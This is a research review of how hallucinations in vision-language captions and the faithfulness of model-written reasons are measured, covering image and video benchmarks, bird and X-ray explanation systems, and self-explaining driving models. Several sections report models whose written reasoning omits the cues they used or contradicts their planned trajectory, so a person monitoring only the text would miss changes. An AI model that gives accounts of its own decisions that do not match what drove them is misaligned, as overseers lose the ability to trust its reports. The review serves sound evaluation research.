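POPE, a test from 2023, uses yes-or-no questions, so there are no captions to interpret. Each of 500 MSCOCO pictures comes with questions about three objects that are present and three that are absent (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025, *RePOPE*). In the hardest version, the absent objects are those that most often appear with the ones in the picture, so a picture of a table without chairs may come with the question "Is there a chair in the image?". Such questions can expose a strong expectation, but they cannot show how often a model would mention the chair unprompted. In an example from *ARGUS* (Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2025), a model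 correctly confirmed that there was one chameleon in a video, then described two.

ARGUS instead checks long video captions sentence by sentence. People wrote descriptions of 500 videos, averaging 477 words each, and GPT-4o decides whether the human description supports each sentence of the caption under test. Each unsupported sentence adds a penalty of 1, and each pair of correct actions in the wrong order adds 0.1. The total is divided by the highest penalty that a caption of that make-up could have. If a ten-sentence caption has two unsupported sentences and three correct actions in reverse order, which make three misordered pairs, its penalty is 2 + 3 × 0.1 = 2.3 out of a possible 7.3, or about 32%. Swapping the two texts gives the omission score, which depends on how much of the human description the caption supports.

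The hallucination and omission scores have to be read together. A version of the open model LLaVA-NeXT-Video trained on preferences between answers had a hallucination score of 45%, close to the 41% of Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best model in the test. But its omission score was 85%, against about 60% for Gemini, so it seems to have avoided errors partly by leaving things out. The hallucination scores are probably too high for all models, because true details that the human writer didn't mention also count as unsupported.

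### Current models on still images

*Not Every Mention Is a Claim* (Hsu, Kirtane and Huang, 2026) tested five open models on 2,000 MSCOCO pictures each and checked every object that their captions described as present. In LLaVA-1.5's captions, 28.2% of these objects were hallucinated. For the four newer models, which have 3 to 8 billion parameters, the figure was between 5.7% and 8.9%. The comparison did not include the largest commercial models, which may do better.

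Hsu and colleagues also show that CHAIR has become less reliable as models have improved. A caption can name an object without claiming that it is there, as in "a bench for people to sit on", "a poster of a horse", "no cars are visible" or "possibly a remote control". CHAIR counted about half of such mentions as hallucinations. These miscounted mentions make up about 2% of the hallucinations that CHAIR reports for LLaVA-1.5, but 28–37% for the newer models, because those models hedge and qualify more and invent less. Developers could therefore improve a modern model's CHAIR score by training it to express less doubt.

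The distinction also applies to the caption about the bin with "a picture of a dog on it". That caption does not claim that a dog is present, so by this standard it contains no hallucinated dog. It is still wrong, because the picture is of a face. Separating mentions of objects from claims that they are present corrects the count of objects, but someone still has to check the claims the caption does make.

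POPE has become less useful for different reasons. When Neuhaus and Hein checked its answers, they found that 9.3% of the questions labeled "yes" should have been labeled "no", often because a lookalike had been mistaken for the object, such as parsley for broccoli. A further 13.8% were ambiguous. After the corrections, the model with the highest average score of the 17 tested fell to tenth place. The corrected version is not much harder, since many models get more than 90% right both for objects that are present and for objects that are absent. Researchers still use both tests. For example, *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) evaluates its method with CHAIR on 500 pictures and with POPE.

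### Events in video

Video captions can also contain errors about what happened and in what order. In *NOAH*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) inserted a clip from one video into another and compared captions of the result with a list of its events. The videos contained about six events on average.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Captions with an invented or misdescribed event | 44% | 49% |
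| Share of described events that were wrong | 10% | 14% |
| Captions that omitted an original event | 57% | 86% |
| Share of original events omitted | 15% | 26% |
| Share of inserted events omitted | 19% | 40% |

As with CHAIR, the same captions look much worse when errors are counted per caption rather than per event. Both models also omitted inserted events more often than original ones. Lee and colleagues attribute this to a preference for a coherent story, which an unrelated clip would disrupt. Their controlled comparison only partly supports this. Three open models omitted the inserted event more often in the combined video than when they saw the clip alone, but they saw eight frames of the clip alone and only one in the combined video, so they had much less evidence of it. Adding one foreign frame also slightly raised the share of wrong events in all three models, for instance from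 48% to 52%. This increase in invented events is harder to attribute to reduced evidence, because the original frames stayed the same.

*What Happens When* (2025) tested models' expectations about the order of events by changing that order in videos. Models tended to report the plausible sequence rather than the one in the video. The paper also found that models could often answer the questions in older video tests without understanding the order of events.

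The leading models of late 2026 do much better on short sequences of actions. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EvOrderBench*, gave models a few frames and asked which of two actions came first, with "unclear" as a third option. In one example, a lamp is off and a notebook is closed in the early frames. In the later frames the lamp is on and the notebook is open, but the frames don't show which action came first.

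| | Correct order when the frames settle it | "Unclear" when they do not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 97.7% | 96.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.8% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, with reasoning | 95.0% | 83.3% |
| MiniCPM-V4.7 | 93.9% | 21.6% |

The last two are open models. A test that required a definite answer would have hidden most of the difference between MiniCPM and the others, and would have counted MiniCPM's lucky guesses as correct. These results can't be read directly as error rates for captions, because the prompt told models to answer "unclear" unless the frames established the order. An ordinary request for a description doesn't include that instruction, and a narrative has to put one event before the other.

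### One hallucination, two possible causes

All these scores compare text with the scene, or with what people wrote about it, so they cannot explain an error. Two captioners might both report a chair beside a table when the object there is a low plant stand. The first encoded the stand as a chair, and its caption matches what it encoded. The second encoded nothing like a chair, but its decoder added one because the caption mentioned a table. CHAIR counts one hallucinated object for each. Omissions are ambiguous in the same way, since a captioner that leaves out a lamp may have failed to encode it or may have learned that people rarely mention lamps.

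Some tests group questions by the cause of error they are meant to expose. *Exploring Hallucination of Large Multimodal Models in Video Understanding* (2025) has separate groups for conflicts with prior knowledge, conflicts with context and lack of ability. A model's error may still have a different cause. For example, it can fail a question about prior knowledge because it didn't make out what the video shows.

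Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DO-Bench*, changed the picture and the wording separately. They used 124 scenes, most of them computer-generated, each with an object that was present but out of place. To test perception, they cropped the picture around the object and asked whether it was there. To test the influence of words, they kept the full picture and preceded the question with a false statement that the object was absent, worded with confidence ranging from "I suspect" to "I am certain". They also asked similarly misleading questions about objects they had removed from the picture. InstructBLIP-7B, an older open model, and GPT-5.2 scored about the same for perception (89 and 88 out of 100), but InstructBLIP-7B scored only 8 for resistance to misleading words, while GPT-5.2 scored 85.

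This separates two weaknesses of a model but does not identify why a particular caption mentions a chair. A user's false statement also influences a model differently from the model's own earlier words, and a model may be susceptible to only one of them. To tell whether the model mistook a plant stand for a chair or added the word out of habit, researchers need evidence from the image representation, which sometimes contains the correct information when the text is wrong. The cause is uncertain for correct captions too, since a decoder that adds "chair" after "table" out of habit will often be right.

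## Sentences that give reasons for a visual decision

A caption describes only the picture. A sentence such as "This is a western grebe because it has a red eye" also claims that the red eye led the system to its answer. A reader can check the picture for a red eye, but can't tell from the picture whether the system used it.

The first networks that learned to write such sentences date from 2016 to 2018, and each was attached to a classifier or a question-answering network. Today's vision-language models write reasons themselves, often before they answer. The older systems are obsolete, but they have so few parts that it is easy to see where a reason came from.

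### A bird classifier with a sentence generator

Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, started with a classifier that identified 200 species of North American birds with 84% accuracy. They added a second network, the generator, which received the classifier's predicted species and 8,192 numbers from its second-to-last layer. The generator wrote a sentence much as a captioning network does, and the program added an opening such as "This is a western grebe because".

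The generator was trained on nearly 12,000 photographs, each with five sentences written by people. These people were asked to describe the birds, not to explain how to tell species apart. "A large bird with a white neck and a black back" fits both a western grebe and a Laysan albatross, and a generator that only imitated such sentences could easily leave out the red eye that distinguishes the two.

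To get more distinctive wording, Hendricks and colleagues trained a third network to guess the species from a sentence alone, and used its guesses as a reward. If w is a sentence from the generator and C is the bird's true species, the reward is

R(w) = p(C | w),

the probability that the third network gives to C after reading w. Training increased two things together: the probability that the generator gave to the human sentences, and the average reward of the sentences it produced itself. Whenever the generator produced a sentence, training made that sentence more likely in proportion to its reward. To use made-up numbers, "this is a black bird" might earn 0.05 for a bronzed cowbird and "this is a black bird with a red eye" might earn 0.4. Training would then push eight times as hard towards the sentence with the eye.

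The third network could name the species from only 22% of human sentences that were new to it, because many fit several species. This was still enough to guide the generator. After training, the third network could name the species from 59% of the generator's sentences.

### Good scores without the picture

Hendricks and colleagues compared the full generator with four reduced versions. They used CIDEr to measure how closely each generated sentence resembled the human descriptions of the same picture. They also ranked all 200 species by how closely their human descriptions resembled the generated sentence, and noted where the true species ranked. Two experienced bird watchers then ranked the five versions' explanations for 91 pictures.

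| What the generator had | CIDEr (higher is better) | Rank of the true species (1 to 200) | Bird watchers' average rank (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 42.0 | 24.4 | 3.11 |
| Species only | 43.8 | 15.8 | 2.92 |
| Picture and species | 44.7 | 17.7 | 2.97 |
| Picture and reward | 51.9 | 19.8 | 3.22 |
| Picture, species and reward | 56.7 | 13.1 | 2.78 |

The full version did best on every measure. The species-only version never received the picture, so it wrote the same sentence for every picture of a species. Even so, its sentences resembled the descriptions of individual pictures slightly more than the picture-only version's did, and the bird watchers ranked it second. Knowing the species is evidently enough to write a plausible reason for identifying a bird as that species. The watchers' preferences were mild, though, since ranking at random would give every version an average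 rank of 3.

### Absent features and unused ones

The species label can make the generator describe features that are not in the picture. When Hendricks and colleagues gave it the wrong label "painted bunting" for pictures of a cliff swallow and a Baltimore oriole, it described both birds in colours they did not have. It produced the phrase "a red belly green head and a yellow throat" word for word for two of the three test pictures, only one of which showed a painted bunting.

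The picture did have some influence. Many downy woodpeckers have a red spot on the head, and the species-only version mentioned the spot every time. Of the two woodpeckers the paper compares, the full version mentioned it only for the bird that had one. But the reward doesn't discourage mentioning features that aren't visible, because the network that computes it never receives the picture. Mentioning a red eye earns the same reward whether the eye is visible or behind a leaf. Only imitation of the human sentences works against this, since people seldom describe what they can't see.

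A feature can also be visible in the image and have nothing to do with the classifier's answer. The generator received the classifier's numbers and its answer, but no information about which numbers had led to the answer. Suppose the classifier had learned to recognize western grebes by the water around them, as the wolf classifier relied on snow. The generator would still have written about the red eye, because doing so earns the reward. The intervention with wrong labels tested the generator and showed that its sentences depended on the label. To test the classifier, someone would have to paint the eye black and see whether the answer changed.

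Hendricks and colleagues distinguished "introspection" explanations, which describe how a model reached its output, from "justification" explanations, which describe how the visible evidence fits the output. They chose to produce justifications because these may be more useful to non-experts. But both kinds use the word "because", and a reader has no way to tell them apart.

### Checking each phrase against the picture

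Two years later, in *Grounding Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018) tried to remove mentions of absent features. Their program has the 2016 generator write 100 sentences about a picture and cuts each sentence into phrases such as "red beak" and "black face". A separate network, trained on other photographs, finds the region that best matches each phrase and scores the match. These scores are hard to compare, because a correct "yellow belly" can score much lower than a correct "yellow eye" when the belly has no clear outline. Another network, the phrase critic, therefore combines the phrases, regions and scores into one score for the sentence. The program discards clumsy sentences and keeps the highest-scoring one of the rest.

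The critic learned from pairs of sentences, one written by a person about the picture and one with altered details, such as a black head instead of a red one. The training penalty for each pair was

max(0, S(altered) − S(original) + 1),

where S is the critic's score. If the original scores 2.0 and the altered sentence 1.6, the penalty is 0.6. It disappears once the original is ahead by a full point.

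On 2,000 pictures, human raters found every phrase correct in about 60% of the sentences the critic selected, compared with about 52% for the old generator. The share of correct phrases rose only from 76.6% to 78.0%, so either the remaining errors were concentrated in fewer sentences or the critic tended to select sentences with fewer phrases. Some errors came from the check itself. For example, the program accepted "red beak" when a bird with a black beak was holding a red fruit.

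Because this kind of check doesn't involve the classifier, even a perfect one would only make the sentence true to the scene. The program's sentences about why a bird is *not* some other species have the same problem. For a crested auklet, it outputs that the bird is not a red-faced cormorant because it lacks a long flat bill. The program takes phrases from a similar picture of a cormorant and picks the one that fits the auklet worst. The sentence suggests that a long flat bill would have changed the classifier's answer, but the program does not test this.

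### Pointing at the evidence

*Multimodal Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) pairs each sentence with a map that highlights part of the picture. One network answers a question about the picture or names the activity in it. A second network takes the picture, the question and the answer, assigns weights to the squares of a 14 × 14 grid over the picture, and writes its sentence mainly from the heavily weighted squares. For the question "Is this a healthy meal?", it might highlight a hot dog and write that the meal contains one.

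The map does show which squares the second network used to write the sentence, but not which squares the first network used to answer. The first network has its own map, and Park and colleagues compared both maps with regions that people had marked as the evidence. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps put the squares in the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated. For activities, the explaining network's map scored 0.39 and the answering network's scored 0.01. For questions, the scores were 0.34 and 0.22. Park and colleagues present this as better pointing, and the explaining network's map is the better guide to the evidence. As a report on the answering network, it is worrying, because it highlights what a person would have looked at while the answering network was weighting other parts of the picture.

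The training sentences have the same bias. Annotators knew the correct activity when they completed the sentence "I can tell the person is doing (action) because..", so the explaining network learned how people justify correct answers. It also justified wrong answers. When the answering network mistook an activity for vacuuming, the explaining network highlighted an object that looked like a vacuum cleaner and cited it as the reason.

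Park and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people judge the system. Participants saw the picture, the correct answer and the explanation, but not the system's answer, and guessed whether the system had been right. For activities, they guessed correctly 80.5% of the time, compared with 51.5% without an explanation. For questions, the figures were 70% and 57.5%. Much of this gain may come simply from explanations that reveal the system's wrong answer. If the correct answer is "mowing lawn" and the explanation mentions a vacuum cleaner, people can spot the error without learning anything about how it arose.

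### Models that write their reasoning first

Many current vision-language models write a chain of reasoning before they answer. Everything the model has written becomes input for the words that follow, so the reasons can affect the answer. The bird generator's sentence cannot, because it is written after the decision. But a model's reasons may still have no effect, since it can also go straight from its internal state to an answer and produce reasoning that happens to fit.

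When Asadi and colleagues withheld the images from leading models, the models' written reasoning often described an image that would support the chosen answer, and did not mention the cues they had presumably picked up from the question. Naming the test that a question came from raised accuracy significantly, which suggests that the models had learned the test's patterns. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, the training that stopped models from describing blank images also made them decline to answer some questions about usable images.

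Models can leave out the real reason even when they have the image. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) studied how models respond to biases in the text of a question and in the picture. The models' reasoning rarely mentioned subtle biases in the picture, but mentioned explicit ones in the text more often, even in models trained specifically to reason. This is a serious weakness, because an investigator would hope to read about biases such as the snow behind the wolves. In some chains of thought, the model reasoned correctly and then abruptly switched to a different answer, which is a warning sign.

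### Scoring the steps that describe the picture

Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, split chains of reasoning into single steps. A perception step reports something from the picture, such as "there are three cups on the table". An inference step builds on earlier steps, such as "so one guest has no cup". Only perception steps can be checked against the picture. A judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, first writes a detailed description of the picture for its own use, then sorts the steps and marks each perception step as grounded in the picture or not. The unfaithful perception rate is the share of perception steps marked as ungrounded.

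Two people annotated 300 examples for comparison. The judge's agreement with them (1 is perfect) was 0.93 on which steps were perception, but only 0.69 on which of those were correct. This method covers counts, colours and positions, which CHAIR ignores. Uppaal and colleagues call the result "visual faithfulness", but the judge measures whether the steps are true to the scene, not whether they are faithful to the model.

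ThinkLite-VL, a small open model, had an error rate of 8.4% per perception step on a test of fine visual differences. At that rate, about 36% of chains with five perception steps would contain at least one error, assuming errors are independent. The accuracy of the steps often didn't match that of the answer, with false steps leading to correct answers and true steps to wrong ones.

Uppaal and colleagues then had a stronger model flag the false steps, after which ThinkLite-VL rewrote them.

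| Model that flagged false steps | Unfaithful perception rate | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 35.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.7% | 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 2.1% | 32.0% |
| ThinkLite-VL itself | 6.5% | 33.3% |

When Qwen flagged the errors, the steps became much more accurate but the answers got slightly worse. If the answers had depended on these steps, correcting them should normally have helped. The result with Claude looks better, though the flagging model and the judge come from the same family and may miss the same errors.

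### Replacing the evidence

Some models can zoom in on part of a picture while they reason. The program crops the region the model selects and adds it to the chain of reasoning alongside the text. These crops seem to show where the model found its evidence. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, tested this by altering the crops and the text separately. In one run, they left the text alone and replaced each crop with one from elsewhere in the picture that overlapped the original by less than about 10%. In another, they kept the crops and had GPT-4o insert mistakes into the text.

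They also had GPT-4o score the crops. A crop is relevant if GPT-4o finds that it supports the model's answer. The crops are sufficient if GPT-4o can work out the correct answer from them alone. These are the averages on V* Bench, which tests finding small things in large pictures. Changes in accuracy are in percentage points.

| | Relevant | Sufficient | Change in accuracy with wrong crops | Change in accuracy with wrong text |
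|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 50.0% | 59.4% | −1.1 | −13.1 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 26.2% | 41.0% | −1.6 | −8.2 |
| Liu and colleagues' model | 61.3% | 75.9% | −3.7 | −17.8 |

Replacing the crops barely affected the performance of DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, while mistakes in the text hurt it considerably. Liu and colleagues blame the usual training reward, which encourages models to include crops but doesn't check whether the crops show anything useful. Their own model, modeled on Pixel-Reasoner, earned an extra reward if the crops were sufficient for the correct answer, and a larger one if they were also small. Without the incentive to keep crops small, the model learned to "zoom in" on very large regions, even the entire picture.

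With the new reward, the crops' sufficiency was 35 points higher than for Pixel-Reasoner, but the effect of replacing the crops grew by only about 2 points. On a second test, with still larger pictures, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. So a judge can find the evidence in a chain much better, even though the answers depend on it only slightly more. GPT-4o's ability to answer from a crop depends on the crop and on GPT-4o, so it is weak evidence about the model that requested the crop.

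However, the small effect of wrong crops doesn't prove that the original crops were useless. The model still had the full picture and any text it had written after zooming in. If that text already included "the umbrella is red", the model no longer needed the crop. The measure also counts only the net change in accuracy, so a wrong answer that became right would cancel out a right answer that became wrong. The experiment does show fairly clearly that these models' answers depend on the text in the chain.

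### Separating three questions about a reason

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, asked models whether a picture would persuade people of a message. Given the message "Make coffee at home", one model called a picture persuasive because it showed a coffee machine, although human raters found it unpersuasive. The picture did show a coffee machine, so the mistake was in treating that as enough to persuade people.

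Lee and colleagues scored the models' reasons in three ways. Groundedness is whether the picture supports what the reasons say about it, and consistency is whether the decision follows from the reasons. Sensitivity is an intervention test. GPT-5 reads the reasons and writes an instruction to weaken the evidence they cite, and an image editor carries it out. The reasons pass if the model then gives its original decision a lower probability:

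log P(decision | original picture) − log P(decision | edited picture) > 0.

A fall from 0.80 to 0.79 passes, and so does a fall from 0.80 to 0.10, though Lee and colleagues report that tiny changes had little effect on their results.

They then trained four small models on reasons written by larger ones. Average groundedness rose from 61.5% to 79.3% and consistency rose by about 9 points, but sensitivity fell, most of all for LLaVA. They suggest that the larger models had listed many details, including minor ones, and that the small models learned to cite details that hardly affected their decisions. If so, training a model to give richer and more accurate reasons can make those reasons less faithful.

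Every part of this measurement has some error. The groundedness judge, GPT-6 Astra, agreed only moderately with people and tended to be stricter. People judged that about a quarter of the edited pictures had not changed as intended, and an edit can also alter things that the reasons never mentioned. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their scores cannot establish that a model relied on its stated reasons.

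### Doctors reading reasons for chest X-ray findings

Unfaithful or false reasons matter more if people act on them. In *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), 85 doctors and medical students each examined 80 chest X-rays with advice from an AI system. All had training in reading X-rays, but none was a specialist radiologist. The advice named one finding, such as pneumonia, and was correct for 70% of the X-rays. Participants then marked the finding as not present, maybe present or definitely present.

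Each participant saw 20 X-rays with the advice alone, 20 with a heat map of the regions that influenced the classifier, 20 with a written explanation, and 20 with both. The system that wrote the explanations was designed much like the 2016 bird generator. One network predicted the finding, and a second, trained on radiologists' reports, generated a sentence from the X-ray and that finding.

Overall accuracy was similar across the four conditions. But when the advice was wrong, participants who saw only text were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those who saw text and a heat map, and 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw only a heat map. Participants still liked the text best. They also thought the system with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both gave advice from the same classifier.

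Three radiologists had rated how much correct information each explanation contained. When the advice was wrong, comparatively correct explanations did more harm, making participants 10.1 points more likely to agree with the advice than if they had seen no explanation. A sentence can accurately describe a shadow on the lung but attribute it to the wrong disease, and the accurate description then makes the wrong diagnosis more convincing. Poor explanations of wrong advice could help participants notice the error.

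The combination of text and heat map was the most useful when good explanations accompanied correct advice and poor ones accompanied wrong advice. In those cases it raised accuracy by 6.3 points over advice alone and 7.1 points over text alone. It also took about seven seconds longer per X-ray than advice alone. An actual system cannot ensure that explanations and advice match in this way, since that would require detecting when its advice was wrong.

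Kayser and colleagues point out that their ratings measure factual correctness, not faithfulness. The study therefore can't show whether doctors would have done better with text that reported what the classifier had used. If the classifier had relied on a label at the edge of the film, for example, a faithful sentence would presumably have made them wary.

### Readers who cannot see the picture

The doctors could compare the text with the X-ray, but a blind person who asks a phone about a photograph or someone who receives only a robot's report can't check the text against the image. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a quality score next to the explanation would help such readers.

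They combined two scores, visual fidelity and contrastiveness. For visual fidelity, GPT-4o turns the explanation into yes-or-no questions about the picture and answers them, and the score is the share of "yes" answers. For contrastiveness, another model estimates how strongly the explanation supports each possible answer, and the score is the chosen answer's share of the total. In one example, a model answered "noon" for a photograph taken in the afternoon, citing the shadows and a clock but not the time on the clock. Half of the answers about the visual details were "yes", so visual fidelity was 0.50. The estimated support was 0.98 for "noon", 0.72 for "afternoon" and 0.01 for "morning", so contrastiveness was 0.98 / 1.71 = 0.57. The product of the two scores is about 0.29, which is a fairly clear warning.

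In the main experiment, 30 participants per condition saw a question, a model's answer and its explanation, but not the picture, and judged whether the answer was correct. On general questions about photographs, adding the product of the two scores raised their accuracy by 11.1 percentage points over the explanation alone and reduced the rate at which they believed wrong answers by 15.4 points.

The participants seem to have followed the number without much regard for what it meant, because the results were nearly identical when He and colleagues displayed the same numbers under a different name, such as "AI confidence". The benefit therefore depends on how well the score tracks correct answers, and it does not always do so. On questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, GPT-4o's correct answers received slightly lower scores on average than its wrong ones. He and colleagues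 attribute this mainly to a strict answer key that rejected valid answers.

They also tried replacing the visual fidelity score with a list of which details GPT-4o could and could not confirm. Participants did somewhat better with the list than with the score. If the list shows that GPT-4o could not confirm the shadows, a reader knows which part of the explanation to doubt, but not whether the model used the shadows to decide that it was noon.

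## Driving models that explain themselves and whether the text matches the manoeuvre

A driving model outputs a trajectory, a list of positions the car should reach over the next few seconds. Many recent models also write a reason, such as "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk". Researchers can measure the trajectory in metres without reading the reason, so they can check whether the two agree. They can also edit the reason and measure how far the trajectory moves.

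### Tying the reason to the controller's attention

Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, built an early system of this kind from two networks, a controller and an explanation generator. To train the generator, they asked people familiar with American traffic rules to watch dashcam videos as if they were driving instructors. These annotators wrote down what the driver did (the car was changing to the left lane, for instance) and, separately, why (a school bus ahead was stopping). The resulting dataset, BDD-X, has 6,984 videos with over 77 hours of driving and more than 26,000 actions. Its reasons come from observers who didn't know what the drivers were thinking or what any network computes.

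Knowing the manoeuvre already makes such a reason much easier to guess. When two annotators described an action in identical words, their reasons had a CIDEr score of 201. A reason from a different video with the same description scored 137, and reasons picked at random, in a somewhat larger sample, scored 28.

The controller predicts acceleration and change of course from the four latest video frames and the car's current motion. An image network first turns the frames into a grid of 12 × 20 cells with 64 numbers each. The controller then gives each cell a weight, with all weights adding up to 1, and uses the weighted sum of the cells. These weights form its attention map.

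Kim and colleagues trained the generator afterwards, with the controller fixed, so the sentence could not affect the driving. The generator also receives the predicted acceleration and change of course. They tied it to the controller in two ways. With a shared map, the generator works from the controller's own weighted sums. Otherwise it has its own map, and training penalises the KL divergence between the two maps,

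λ Σ a · (log a − log b),

where a is the controller's weight for a cell, b is the generator's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the controller gives 0.8 to a cell with the car ahead and 0.2 to a cell with a road sign. If the generator gives 0.5 to each, the divergence is 0.19. If it gives 0.2 to the car and 0.8 to the sign, the divergence is 0.83, and if the maps are identical, it is 0.

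| Link between the networks | Similarity to human reasons (CIDEr) | Reasons rated correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 64.0% |
| Shared map | 66.1 | 62.4% |
| KL penalty | 69.5 | 66.0% |

The ratings cover 250 clips, so the KL penalty beat the unlinked version by five clips. Part of the penalty's lead in similarity arose because the controllers behind the two linked versions had learned to concentrate their weights on a few cells, while the one behind the unlinked version had not. Without this concentration, the penalty raised the score only from 62.0 to 64.2.

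Even identical maps would show only that both networks used the same part of the picture. The 64 numbers for a cell can encode the shape, colour and brightness of what is there. The controller might brake in response to a growing dark patch, while the generator classifies the patch as a truck and outputs that the truck is stopping. The shared map has the same weakness, because each network has its own parameters and can use different numbers from the same sum. The generator also receives the predicted acceleration, so when the car is slowing it can add a common reason for slowing. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some regions with high weights may have no effect on the controller.

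### From camera images to a reason and a trajectory

Current systems combine both tasks in a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and produces text and an action. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one. A language model receives the encoded camera images and the car's recent motion, and writes a short reason, which NVIDIA calls a chain of causation. A separate decoder then turns random noise into 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature in ten steps. These pairs determine the car's path for the next 6.4 seconds.

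At every step, the decoder has access to the language model's internal states for the images, the motion and the reason. It can therefore use the reason, but it can also get everything it needs from the images.

NVIDIA collected reasons under stricter rules than Kim and colleagues had. BDD-X annotators could watch a whole video and cite something that happened after the driver's decision. For Alpamayo-R1, the evidence has to come from the two seconds before the decision, the decision has to come from a fixed list, and remarks such as "sunny weather" do not count as causes. People labeled roughly a tenth of the data and models such as GPT-5 labeled the rest, so the reasons still come from observers rather than the driver.

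Learning to write out its reasoning improved the model's driving. On difficult scenes, the best of six attempts was on average 0.87 metres from the path the car actually took, down from 0.99 metres. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, would call such reasoning functional because it improves performance, whether or not it is faithful.

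The text of a driving model can fail in three ways. Suppose the car ahead is braking. The model may generate text saying that it is slowing for a cyclist when there is no cyclist, so the text is ungrounded in the scene. The text may correctly mention the car ahead and state that the model will slow down while the model plans to accelerate, so the text contradicts the trajectory. Or the model may slow down as stated, but would have done so whatever text it generated, so the text has no influence on the driving. Checking the text against the video reveals the first failure and checking it against the trajectory reveals the second, but neither check reveals the third on an ordinary drive because the text matches both.

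### Text that does not fit the scene

In *Commit2Drive*, Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026) found ungrounded text in ORION, a model whose object detectors and language model can be compared directly. They asked the language model whether there was a hazard, meaning a road user who would meet the front of the car within three seconds. Its answer contradicted the detectors on 12.9% of the frames that could be scored. The language model was wrong in 84% of these disagreements, so the correct information was usually available inside the system.

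Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) obtained a better result for three other models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They took the object that a model had named as its reason, erased it from every camera image along with its shadows and reflections, and ran the model again. They did this for 157 objects named by Alpamayo-1.5, 164 by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 by AutoVLA. None of the new texts treated the erased object as still present, which is good evidence that the texts depend on the images.

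The trajectory did not always change with the text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. Without the truck, it wrote that it would nudge left because of another vehicle, but its planned path stayed about the same.

### Text that contradicts the trajectory

Zhang and colleagues compare text and trajectory automatically, using a fixed rule that assigns a speed decision to any trajectory. The decision is "stop" if the final speed is below 0.5 m/s, "slow" or "accelerate" if the speed falls or rises by more than 1 m/s, and "keep" otherwise. They tested MindDrive on simulated routes, where it output its intended speed as a phrase such as "maintain moderate speed". The decision in the text differed from the one in the planned trajectory on 83.5% of frames. Most often, the text described a steady speed while the planned trajectory accelerated. In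 one run, MindDrive repeatedly output text describing a slow or moderate speed, planned to speed up, and hit a pedestrian.

When the text and the trajectory conflict, the text is usually the less accurate of the two. On recorded drives, where Zhang and colleagues could compare both with an expert driver, the text was wrong in 71% of conflicts and the trajectory in 13%. Poor training data probably contributed, since MindDrive's training examples included speed phrases that matched the expert's driving over the next three seconds in only 40% of frames.

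A low rate of disagreement can be misleading too. On the simpler question of whether to yield, by stopping or slowing, MindDrive's text and plan disagreed on only 19.8% of frames. But two unrelated outputs that each yielded on 10% of frames would disagree on just 18%. Zhang and colleagues therefore divide the observed disagreement by the amount expected from unrelated outputs with the same frequencies, so 0 means perfect agreement and 1 means the level expected by chance. MindDrive scored 0.84 for yielding and 0.95 for speed.

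Manalu and colleagues instead tested direction, selecting scenes in which the text described a move to the left or right and checking whether the trajectory ended on that side. AutoVLA's trajectory matched its text in 187 of 202 scenes from one dataset and 66 of 74 from another. Alpamayo-1.5's matched in 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, both no better than chance.

The figures for the two Alpamayo models may exaggerate the problem. The list of decisions in *Alpamayo-R1* includes "nudges", brief shifts to one side to pass an obstacle. A car that nudges left around a parked van can be back in the middle of its lane six seconds later. If the road bends right, its trajectory then ends on the right, despite the nudge to the left. Comparing the path with the centre of the lane would be fairer.

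Text can also be so vague that it fits many different manoeuvres. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAY THE SAME, ACT DIFFERENTLY*, gave another language model only the reasons that Alpamayo had written for 1,181 clips and asked it to predict whether each planned trajectory came to a stop. It was right for 84.3% of clips, but always answering "no" would have been right for 75.5%.

Alpamayo used only 258 different reasons for all these clips, and 36.9% of the clips had a reason that also appeared with the opposite outcome. The most common reason, to keep distance from the vehicle directly ahead, appeared with plans to travel anywhere from 10 to 208 metres in 6.4 seconds, which are average speeds from walking pace to about 117 km/h. Feng and colleagues also showed that altered images can change the plan while the text stays identical, so a person who monitors only the text would miss the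 change.

### Changing the text and keeping the road

The comparisons so far cannot detect when the text has no influence on the trajectory. Manalu and colleagues tested for this by keeping the images fixed, editing the text the model had written, and having the model compute a new trajectory from the edited text. In some tests, a language model rewrote the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right". In others, they inserted a decision from a different scene or deleted the text altogether.

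Any change of wording may shift a trajectory slightly, so they subtracted the shift caused by a paraphrase with the same meaning. If d is the average distance between the new trajectory and the original one, the effect of an edit is

d(edit) − d(paraphrase).

For scale, they also measured how far the trajectory moved when they blanked the camera images. All figures are in metres.

| | Decision rewritten | Decision from another scene | Text deleted | Images blanked |
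|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.64 | 0.48 | under 0.01 | 3.28 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 3.24 |
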